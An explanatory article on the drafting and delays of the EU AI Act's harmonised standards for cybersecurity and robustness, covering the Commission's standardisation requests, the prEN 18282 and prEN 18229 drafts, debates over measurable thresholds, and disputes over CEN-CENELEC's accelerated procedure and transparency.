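# How the EU's AI Act standards on cybersecurity and robustness were drafted, and why they are late

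## What the Commission asked for in 2023 and changed in 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk either because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or border control, or because it is part of a product that older EU safety laws already regulate, such as a lift or a toy (Annex I). Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

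Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The Act contains no figure for any of them. Lawmakers left the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission requested in May 2023 from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The standards were not ready by the deadline of 30 April 2025, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements.

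### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Robustness, in Article 15(4), is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably despite errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs return as inputs.

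In Article 15(5), cybersecurity means resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The paragraph lists attacks specific to AI: data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), confidentiality attacks, and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the model get them wrong).

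The Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the failure. If a face-recognition camera at a border fails because its lens is dirty, that is a robustness problem, but if it fails because a traveller wears glasses with a printed pattern that makes the model identify them as someone else, it is a cybersecurity problem. The underlying weakness may be the same in both cases, a model that reacts too strongly to small changes in its input, and machine-learning researchers would call both robustness problems.

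Lawmakers knew there was no settled way to measure accuracy or robustness. Holoyad (2023), writing from the German regulator in *SR on AI*, reported that during the negotiations the European Parliament wanted a new AI Office to bring metrology and benchmarking authorities together and issue non-binding guidance on measuring "appropriate" accuracy and robustness. The final Act instead requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

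### From a legal duty to a standard

A provider may decide for itself what "appropriate" means in Article 15 and defend that decision before an authority, but it is easier to follow a harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Their use is voluntary. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The burden of proof then shifts to the public authorities, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the AI standards.

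The standards are being drafted by JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Danish Standards provides its secretariat. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* lists five working groups: strategic advice (WG 1), operational aspects (WG 2), engineering aspects (WG 3), foundational and societal aspects (WG 4) and cybersecurity (WG 5). WG 5 works with ETSI, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity in general. In May 2025 the chair of JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025), said about 200 experts were directly involved.

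These experts come from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society. Each country's national standards body runs a mirror committee that discusses the European drafts, votes on them at certain stages and sends these experts to the European groups. DGUV Forum's *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz* describes this arrangement for Germany. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

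A standard starts as a working draft in one of the groups. Once the draft is mature, it goes to Enquiry, where the national bodies gather comments from anyone interested and cast a first vote. The group works through the comments, and a second vote, the Formal Vote, normally decides whether CEN and CENELEC publish the text. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and has cited it in the Official Journal. A deadline for CEN and CENELEC therefore always falls some time before providers can rely on the standard.

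### The request of May 2023

The Commission issued a first draft of its request for standards on 20 May 2022, hoping to have them ready when the Act began to apply, which it then expected at the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. It issued a second draft in December 2022 and the final decision, C(2023) 3215, on 22 May 2023. Standards catalogues list the decision as M/593.

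In May 2023, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), so the Commission could not yet ask for harmonised standards. It asked CEN and CENELEC for "European standards" in support of EU policy on AI, and told them to bear in mind that it might later request harmonised ones. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

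The European Commission wrote one sentence on robustness in the annexes to its decision, *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023). It asked for specifications that take account of relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and of the system's interactions with its environment. It did not define robustness, provide a metric or ask for levels.

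The passage on cybersecurity is longer and more concrete. The Commission wanted organisational and technical solutions against malicious third parties, including measures to prevent and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on the underlying IT infrastructure. The solutions had to suit "the relevant circumstances and risks", and the drafters had to take account of the planned Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

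The Commission treated accuracy more carefully than robustness. It defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed and, where justified, asked for metrics and defined levels specific to certain kinds of system. This definition answered a complaint that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had made in early 2022, which Shrishak (2023) recalled in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*. The Council had pointed out that "accuracy" in the narrow statistical sense can mislead, since a cancer test may score well on it and still miss many cancers. Robustness can mislead in a similar way, since a system can withstand noise and still fail when the lighting changes, but the Commission left the committee to resolve that problem.

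For all ten subjects, the standards had to contain, as far as necessary and in the light of the state of the art, procedures for verification, validation and testing, along with "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for checking compliance. The same annex defines the state of the art as consolidated knowledge that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. Asking for both objective criteria and accepted practice is reasonable for a mature technology, but the two demands conflict for robustness, because a committee that restricts itself to accepted practice may find very few objective criteria to write down.

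The annex allowed the drafters to add "vertical" specifications for particular sectors or uses. Where they could not provide for every intended purpose, they had to at least set out a range of technical options for providers to choose from. But the Commission spelled out what such specific provisions should contain only for human oversight and accuracy.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) already contained most of the May 2023 request, including the ten subjects, the objectively verifiable criteria and nearly the same text on cybersecurity. Its sentence on robustness was slightly fuller and mentioned feedback loops and systems that continue to learn. The final version dropped feedback loops and moved continued learning to the general part. The draft required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI on its possible contribution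 and to give reasons if they could not agree. The final request instead required them to take ETSI's work into account and find suitable forms of cooperation. The decision came more than five months after the draft but extended the deadline by only three months.

### What the existing standards lacked

Agreements with the international bodies ISO and IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt international standards as European ones, which is much faster than drafting new ones. Two reviews examined how far this would work for the AI Act, one shortly before the request and one the year after.

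Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, made the earlier one for ENISA in March 2023. They were fairly optimistic about ordinary security. Because AI is software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, could reduce some of the risks if someone wrote guidance on how to apply them to AI. They found less for the problems that machine learning introduces. Existing standards did not seem to cover tracing the origin of data and AI components, or metrics for robustness. Some aspects of security were still being researched and were perhaps not mature enough for exhaustive standards. They also noted that the choice of security measures depends on an analysis of each system, which limits what a general standard can prescribe even when the research is done. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer,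 2024) names Patrick Bezombes as vice-chair of JTC 21, so the committee almost certainly knew of these findings.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, reviewed the matter again in 2024, once the Act was final. Its main objection, set out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, was that the international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank could manage the risks to its own business well without finding out which applicants it wrongly turns down. The JRC also found that the international standards focused on organisations, while the Act needed them to focus on products, and that they did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

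The JRC thought European drafters could build on ISO/IEC standards, which had begun to cover robustness techniques for certain types of AI system. But it cautioned that it might not be possible to list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. Instead, it said, standards should set the criteria by which a provider selects its measures, and the conditions under which it tests and reports the results. Under that approach, no standard would specify a level of robustness for all AI systems. Each provider would have to decide how robust its own system needed to be and justify that decision.

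The international bodies have kept working since both reviews were written, but the gap in robustness seems to have been slow to close. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) discusses ISO/IEC 24029-3, a planned addition to the international series on robustness that should include tests and metrics but covers only neural networks. The paper considers it unlikely that a single extension could give enough detail for very different settings, and warns that providers could be left to interpret generic guidance more or less arbitrarily.

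### The replacement of June 2025

With the Act in force, the Commission had to rewrite its request. It circulated a draft amendment in January 2025 and adopted the new decision, C(2025) 3871, on 23 June. Catalogues list the decision as M/613, and iTeh's *M/613* labels it "Amd 1 to M/593". Legally, however, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals and replaces the 2023 decision rather than amending it, because there was so much to change.

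The 2025 changes kept the ten subjects but required CEN and CENELEC to deliver harmonised standards, which can give a presumption of conformity with the Act and must therefore follow stricter legal rules. Each standard must have an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and shows which requirements it does not cover. Its definitions may not contradict the Act's. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. International standards may serve as a basis only if they are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act. Together, these rules exclude the easiest method, which would have been adopting an ISO text unchanged as a European standard.

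For robustness and cybersecurity, the Commission dropped most of its own descriptions and asked for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4) and Article 15(5). This brought feedback loops back into the robustness standard. The cybersecurity standard also had to cover more. The Commission added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list, required the drafters to provide for detecting, responding to and resolving attacks as well as preventing and controlling them, and described the attackers as "unauthorised" instead of "malicious". This meant extra work for people who had started from the 2023 text, but the task was still the same. Security measures still had to suit the circumstances and the risks, and the Commission still asked for objectively verifiable criteria, with the qualifier "where applicable", and named no level of robustness. The changes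 in the law are therefore unlikely to account for much of the difficulty in these two areas.

Secondary sources disagree about the dates, so the dates in the table come from the texts themselves, including the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025).

| Text | Date | Standards due | Request expires | Progress reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
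| Draft request | 5 December 2022 | 31 January 2025 | 30 November 2025 | every six months |
| M/593 | 22 May 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 28 February 2026 | every six months |
| Draft amendment | 14 January 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 | every three months |
| M/613 | 23 June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 | every three months |

The Commission set a new deadline because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024 and because the subject was technically complex and novel. When the decision was adopted, the deadline was ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so it could arrive about a week before the standards were due. The first of the new quarterly reports was not due until after the deadline. The date had first appeared in January, when it was seven and a half months away, and it looks as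 if the Commission kept it while the decision was being adopted.

The decision sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC's September 2025 presentation to a Council working party, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), instead gives it as August 2026, when the first high-risk requirements were then due to apply. Some of those involved therefore seem to have worked with a different date. The date of 30 April 2025 is more useful for judging how late the standards are, because the Commission set it almost two years in advance.

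## What the cybersecurity and robustness drafts require

Two standards are meant to supply the detail missing from Article 15(4) and (5). Only the cybersecurity standard has gone to Enquiry. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of that project to 2 October 2024, more than sixteen months after the Commission's first request and seven months before the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC planned to open the Enquiry on 27 August 2025, four days before the second deadline for the finished standard, so they would have missed both deadlines even on their own schedule. They opened it on 7 May 2026. The robustness standard is further behind and received its present number only in August 2026.

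### The steps in the cybersecurity draft

The draft, prEN 18282, is subtitled "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". The free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* includes the contents list, introduction, scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of clauses 5 to 12, which hold the requirements. The full text costs at least €149.80 in the German edition, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The headings are detailed enough to show what a provider would have to do, and in what order.

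The provider first identifies the system's operational context, how it runs and which of its assets need protection (clause 6). It then looks for weaknesses specific to AI (clause 7) and for threats that could exploit them (clause 8), and decides which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept (clause 9). The provider can use the results in the risk-management process that the AI Act already requires, and the drafters did not set up a second one.

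Clause 10, the longest, covers how to choose measures against five problems. Four are the attacks named in Article 15(5): data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks (also called model evasion) and confidentiality attacks. In a confidentiality attack, someone could send thousands of images to a border face-recognition system and use its outputs to copy the model or reconstruct faces it was trained on. The fifth is model flaws, which are weaknesses in the model's design or configuration that exist whether or not anyone attacks.

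The drafters distinguish five kinds of measure for each problem: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Against data poisoning, for instance, a provider might check where its images come from, monitor them for odd patterns, withdraw an affected model and retrain it on clean data. "Control" here has the narrower meaning of limiting an attack's consequences over time, so that the system can keep operating at an acceptable risk. For example, a border authority might have officers recheck the riskiest matches.

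Another sub-clause, about a page long, covers generative AI. The definitions include prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions directly or hides them in a document it will process. The JRC had criticised the international standards for neglecting generative systems, and the drafters have at least responded to this criticism. They left conventional IT security to other standards, although the 2023 request had mentioned attacks on the underlying infrastructure.

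Clause 11 requires testing and specifies when in the life cycle it must take place. Its headings cover poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Clause 12 requires the provider to document every step, from the circumstances to the instructions for use.

### How objective the criteria are

In the scope, the drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". The same sentence appears in the original project proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*. The drafters therefore committed to objective criteria before they had written any requirements.

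Whether they kept the promise depends mostly on two parts of clause 11. Sub-clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and the assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can decide the result. A model that withstands an attacker who can only submit images, read the answers and search by trial and error can still fail against one who has the model's internal parameters and can calculate the most damaging change to an image.

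Sub-clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", begins on page 39, which also contains two other kinds of test and the start of clause 12. The whole of 11.5 fits on pages 37 and 38. That leaves hardly any room for pass marks that differ by type of system and attack, so the provider probably has to set its own criteria and test against them, though the headings alone are not enough to be sure.

The third principle in the introduction also allows a provider for whom a technique is "not reasonably attainable" to use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The drafters included this exception because techniques for securing AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. That is a fair reason, but it means an auditor assesses the quality of the justification instead of the protection achieved. Two providers of similar border systems could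 both follow the standard and have quite different levels of protection.

Criteria can be objective without containing a number. An auditor can check whether a provider identified the relevant attacks, recorded its assumptions, ran the tests and stayed within its own limits, and a second auditor would probably reach the same conclusion. The two auditors could still disagree about whether the limits were strict enough, a question Article 15 leaves open by using the word "appropriate".

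The drafters also need to revise some legal wording. Their definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious" third parties, as a recital of the Act does, but Article 15(5) and the 2025 request refer to unauthorised ones. "Unauthorised" covers a well-meaning researcher who probes a system without permission, while "malicious" does not.

The German comment period on the draft closed on 15 July 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists 6 July for the next stage but still shows the draft in Enquiry, without a result. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry shows no result either and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

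### From one robustness standard to another

Robustness was originally one of five subjects, out of the ten in the Commission's request, to be covered in a single document. The other four were logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates that project from 20 March 2024. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated appeal on StandICT.eu, a European site for standards experts, contains the phrase "urgently looking for experts", and it covers only accuracy and robustness. The committee was therefore short of people to work on robustness, in addition to any scientific difficulty.

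In 2025 the committee divided the framework into parts, and Part 2, prEN 18229-2, became "Accuracy and robustness". Part 2 reached a draft that members could comment on, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) gives 6 January 2026 as the end of a comment period. The committee then rearranged the series. By July 2026 a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), showed Part 2 as transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5 (work item JT021059), both begun on 4 August 2026.

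| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | sent to Enquiry in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency (previously accuracy and robustness) | draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | draft dated September 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | registered 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | registered 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The drafters already had the text that members had commented on in January, so the August date does not mean they started again from nothing. DIN's dates are also a poor guide to when drafting begins. For the old Part 2, DIN gives 15 May 2025 in one entry and 9 September 2025 in another, both under the same work item number.

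The catalogue entries give no reason for the split. The order of events suggests that the committee probably moved the nearly finished parts to the front and gave the two difficult ones more time. If so, robustness was holding up the rest of the series. The committee may instead have made the split because the Commission had listed accuracy and robustness as separate subjects, but this is less likely. In early December 2026, nineteen months after the original deadline, the robustness part has a number and a working group but no draft on public sale.

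Until the European standards are ready, providers can use non-binding guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. AESIA revised its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), on 10 December 2025. The guide names the old Part 2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness.

One example in AESIA's guide is a system that detects false reports. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words at random and checks whether the classification stays the same. The guide leaves it to the provider to document its metrics and thresholds. Replacing words at random is a debatable test, because real reports vary in spelling, dialect and detail, and random words don't imitate any of these very well.

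### Why a single pass mark is hard to write

*Lost in Vagueness*, the 2025 paper that doubted whether another international standard would be enough, gives the most careful account of the problem. It starts from the premise that calling a system robust requires specifying what should stay stable, against which changes, and in which setting.

Which aspect of a system's performance should stay stable depends on which mistakes matter. A filter that picks videos suitable for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms as long as its system misses few thefts. If a disturbance made the filter approve fewer videos and the shop's system flag fewer people, the filter would work almost as well as before, but the shop's system could miss too many thefts to be useful.

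The choice of disturbance can matter even more. In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 900 after a change in the lighting and 620 after an adversarial change. It has kept about 95% of its original accuracy in the first test and 65% in the second. If a standard required systems to keep 90%, the model would pass the first test and fail the second. The first result would also come under the robustness standard and the second under the cybersecurity standard.

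The 65% also depends on how much the tester allows each image to be changed, and it would rise if that limit were lower. The share of accuracy kept can also make a poor model look good. A second model that gets 700 images right at first and 690 after the lighting change keeps 99% of its accuracy, yet it makes far more mistakes than the first model in both conditions.

*Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of medical image classifiers that use the same general type of neural network and the same measure of performance. In one, the model detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. The researchers ran six adversarial attacks on it, at three strengths each, because deliberate manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology. In the other, the model looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones,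 because the main worry was a change of population. A standard that prescribed either test for all medical imaging would leave the main risk untested in the other case.

The international drafters have now tried to turn this into a procedure in the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted, is an overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a neural network behaves within limits. The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical methods. In the simplest, the tester measures how much performance drops between normal and disturbed conditions. In the invented example, the drop is 5 percentage points for lighting and 33 for the adversarial change.

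Under the ISO draft, a system counts as robust in a given respect if its drop in performance stays below a threshold. The provider must set that threshold before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use and good practice, and must justify it. ISO doesn't specify a number. For two of the more mathematical methods, it advises against any absolute verdict and recommends using them only to compare models.

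This procedure has two weak points. A provider that hasn't set a threshold at the start is allowed to set one during development, based on how the model performs, so it may be tempted to set it just below the model's result. The provider also writes its own description of the intended domain. In one of ISO's examples, a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, so Austrian German counts as outside its domain. Testing on Austrian speakers then gives customers useful information, but the provider has not promised good results for them.

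*Lost in Vagueness* proposes a layered solution. General standards would set the principles and terms, while standards for particular domains would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute. This fits the range of technical options the Commission asked for in 2023. But it would give more documents to a committee that is already late. Providers' contributions to the repository would also be only informative, so following them would not bring a presumption of conformity.

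### Measurable thresholds or a sound procedure

These authors disagree about how much of the decision a standard should leave to the provider, but none of them asks for a single number that applies to every AI system.

The Commission leaned towards measurable results when it called for objectively verifiable criteria. *Lost in Vagueness* goes further on robustness and calls for requirements clear enough to guide the choice of tests, metrics and thresholds in each domain. The main argument for this is that a provider could otherwise set the level itself and still get the presumption of conformity, and an authority that found the level too low would have to prove it. Authorities and customers also cannot compare two products whose providers chose different tests.

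According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the checklist used to assess harmonised standards requires their mandatory parts to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A draft that relies heavily on the provider's judgement might fail that check and go back to the committee.

The main argument for requiring a procedure rather than fixed numbers is the general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates across domains, which *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out. A committee that set numbers anyway would have to invent them, and could hardly call them accepted practice. *Lost in Vagueness* itself also warns that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while a European standard takes years to write. ISO and AESIA both have the provider make the choice and document it, and the cybersecurity drafters appear to have taken the same approach.

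The JRC partly agrees with both sides. Alongside its criteria for choosing measures, it expected general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. *Lost in Vagueness* calls that combination hardly feasible. That is probably true of requirements covering all systems, but experts could agree on a test, and perhaps on a minimum result, for a narrow use such as reading chest X-rays.

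The JRC had already described the procedural answer in 2024. A committee that accepted it could write a robustness standard without first deciding how robust a system must be, much as WG 5 seems to have done for cybersecurity. The lack of a numerical threshold is therefore a weaker excuse for the delay than it appears. Explaining to every provider how to choose its tests and justify its limits is still a lot of work, and there were too few experts to do it for robustness.

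None of these documents attributes a position on robustness thresholds to a national delegation or a company, so they provide no evidence of a split along those lines. Such a split could exist without appearing in them. The European Trade Union Confederation notes in its newsletter on the committee's work, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

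## Why the standards slipped, and the dispute over speeding them up

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024, seven months before the first deadline, that the AI standards were running well behind. A year later they gave national governments a new timetable, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated on 23 September 2025. They expected the first mature drafts to be ready for public consultation in the last quarter of 2025, and the first finished standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The high-risk requirements were then due to apply in August 2026. Even on this timetable, providers would probably have had to start complying without any cited standards, because the Commission still had to assess and cite each one after publication.

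In October 2025 the Technical Boards, which supervise JTC 21, set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the main standards. That quarter ends in less than four weeks. The first standard written for the AI Act, on quality management, came out in July. The drafts on cybersecurity and logging reached Enquiry in May, and the risk management draft probably did at about the same time, since its Slovenian edition, SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated 1 July. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027, so it will miss the target by at least twelve days. The robustness standard has no public draft and will miss the target by much more.

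### The reasons CEN, CENELEC and the Commission gave

In the September 2025 slides, CEN and CENELEC explained that the standards are highly complex and the first of their kind, and had needed long technical discussions. The committee also had to reach consensus among participants from more than 20 countries. In standardisation, consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points, so a determined minority can hold up a draft for a long time. Many of the committee's experts were also new to drafting standards.

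The last reason may matter more than it seems. An engineer who knows how to fool an image classifier may not know how to write a requirement that an auditor can check, and an experienced standards drafter may never have trained a model. CEN and CENELEC asked the national bodies to support their new experts and to ensure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus. Presumably the committee had been spending time on poor comments that lacked such a consensus. The two organisations had also shortened their administrative processing times and assigned more resources to the work.

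The Commission gave a different main reason for the delays. Officials from DG CONNECT, its digital policy department, linked them largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. The committee had about 200 experts and a stream of newcomers, but both accounts can be true if few of those people could write detailed requirements and had the time to do it. The appeal for experts on accuracy and robustness suggests that this was the case.

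The European Commission provided better evidence in February 2026, when it answered questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. They found problems mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

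Only the first of these problems is closely related to what "robust enough" means. A clause that requires a provider to run "suitable tests" is not detailed enough, and the drafters can't make it more specific unless they know which tests are suitable. The other two are about dividing the work among documents. The committee was still changing that division in August 2026, when it gave accuracy and robustness separate parts. So even if researchers had agreed on how to measure robustness, the drafts would have needed a lot more work in early 2025.

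CEN and CENELEC attributed the delay to the subject matter and the number of people involved, while the Commission attributed it to a lack of experts in a committee that it does not run. Neither side listed the Commission's request for the standards as a cause, although the Commission was rewriting that request during the drafting. Both explanations come from organisations that contributed to the delay, so it would be a mistake to rely on either alone.

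### The decision of October 2025

The Technical Boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. For six of the most delayed drafts, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish each text in place of the responsible working group, which would receive it "for information and final comments". The draft would then go to Enquiry in the usual way.

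The Boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish the standard without a Formal Vote if the national bodies' vote in the Enquiry was positive. CEN and CENELEC would hold the Enquiry comments for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, which sets out these measures, does not name the six drafts. The quality management draft was almost certainly not one of them, because the same statement announced its Enquiry for the coming weeks. The accuracy and robustness draft, still a single draft at the time, probably was. It was far from Enquiry in October, but members then received a text to comment on by 6 January 2026, which would fit a small group finishing the draft quickly.

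It is less clear whether the cybersecurity draft was among the most delayed. When the Boards met, it was only seven weeks past the date planned for its Enquiry, but it took almost seven more months to reach that stage, so it may have been in worse condition than its timetable suggested.

### The objections and the reply

The news service MLex made the decision public. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called it unprecedented and reported strong opposition from specialists involved in the work. A day later, on 23 October, the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the most delayed texts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core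 principles of standardisation.

The project leaders had some reason to complain about the rules. In an annex to the European Commission's February 2026 reply, CEN and CENELEC quote their own internal regulations, under which preparing a European standard "includes a public enquiry, followed by a Formal Vote". But that sentence describes the normal route and does not settle whether the Boards may make exceptions. It also does not address the project leaders' main objection, which was to the small drafting group.

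The project leaders also had an interest in the outcome, because the Boards were taking the final drafting away from people like them, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. A working group that gets a finished text "for information and final comments" has much less influence than one that must agree to it, and companies and civil society groups send experts to the working groups to gain that influence.

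CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was "exceptional and temporary". They said they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in European standardisation. They also said each draft would still go back to its working group, and the Enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

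The Enquiry remains open, but comments can achieve less if the drafters no longer change the text before publication. A comment can help persuade a national body to vote against the draft, but otherwise it can only affect the next edition. Suppose a lawyer objected during the Enquiry to the word "malicious", which the cybersecurity draft uses where the Act has "unauthorised". If the drafters applied the measure strictly, the first edition would still contain the wrong word.

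CEN and CENELEC could answer that providers are better off with an imperfect standard now than with a good one in two years, since a provider without a standard has to interpret Article 15 alone. This is a reasonable argument for a first edition, as long as the second follows quickly. It would be much weaker if the Commission refused to cite the first edition because of its faults, since following it would then give providers no presumption of conformity.

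The Commission seems to have seen that risk. According to ETUC, its officials supported the Boards' decision and promised to check whether each requested standard was fit for citation before it went to Enquiry. An early check makes sense if there will be little chance to correct the text later. The cybersecurity draft went to Enquiry about five months afterwards with "malicious" still in its definition, so the officials either missed the word or did not think it mattered.

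The Commission also had the more drastic option of writing common specifications itself. In its February 2026 reply, it said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

It is unclear how much time the October measures saved. Three drafts reached Enquiry in or around May 2026, and some might have taken longer without the small group. If the robustness draft was one of the six, the measures plainly didn't work for it. Ten months after the decision, the committee gave it a new number and a new place in the series.

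### Complaints about secrecy and industry influence

The membership of JTC 21 had drawn separate criticism before the October decision. Euronews (2025) reported in January that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, had counted 143 members of the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while civil society made up 9%. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

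The Commission, by contrast, has cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts do not necessarily conflict, because they may cover different people, and a self-employed consultant could be counted as industry in the first and as an independent in the second. Outsiders cannot check either count, since the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official figures.

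The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September.

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". One of Anjinho's questions was how that fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice said that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. The Commission answered that it monitors the process and assesses the results, but may not interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21.

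On openness, the Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the technical knowledge. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing names and minutes. Against publication, the Commission relied on the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission has cited it, so the public's right to see EU law does not extend to drafts.

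Anjinho did not accept that this settled the question. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president dated 30 April, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards, not on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

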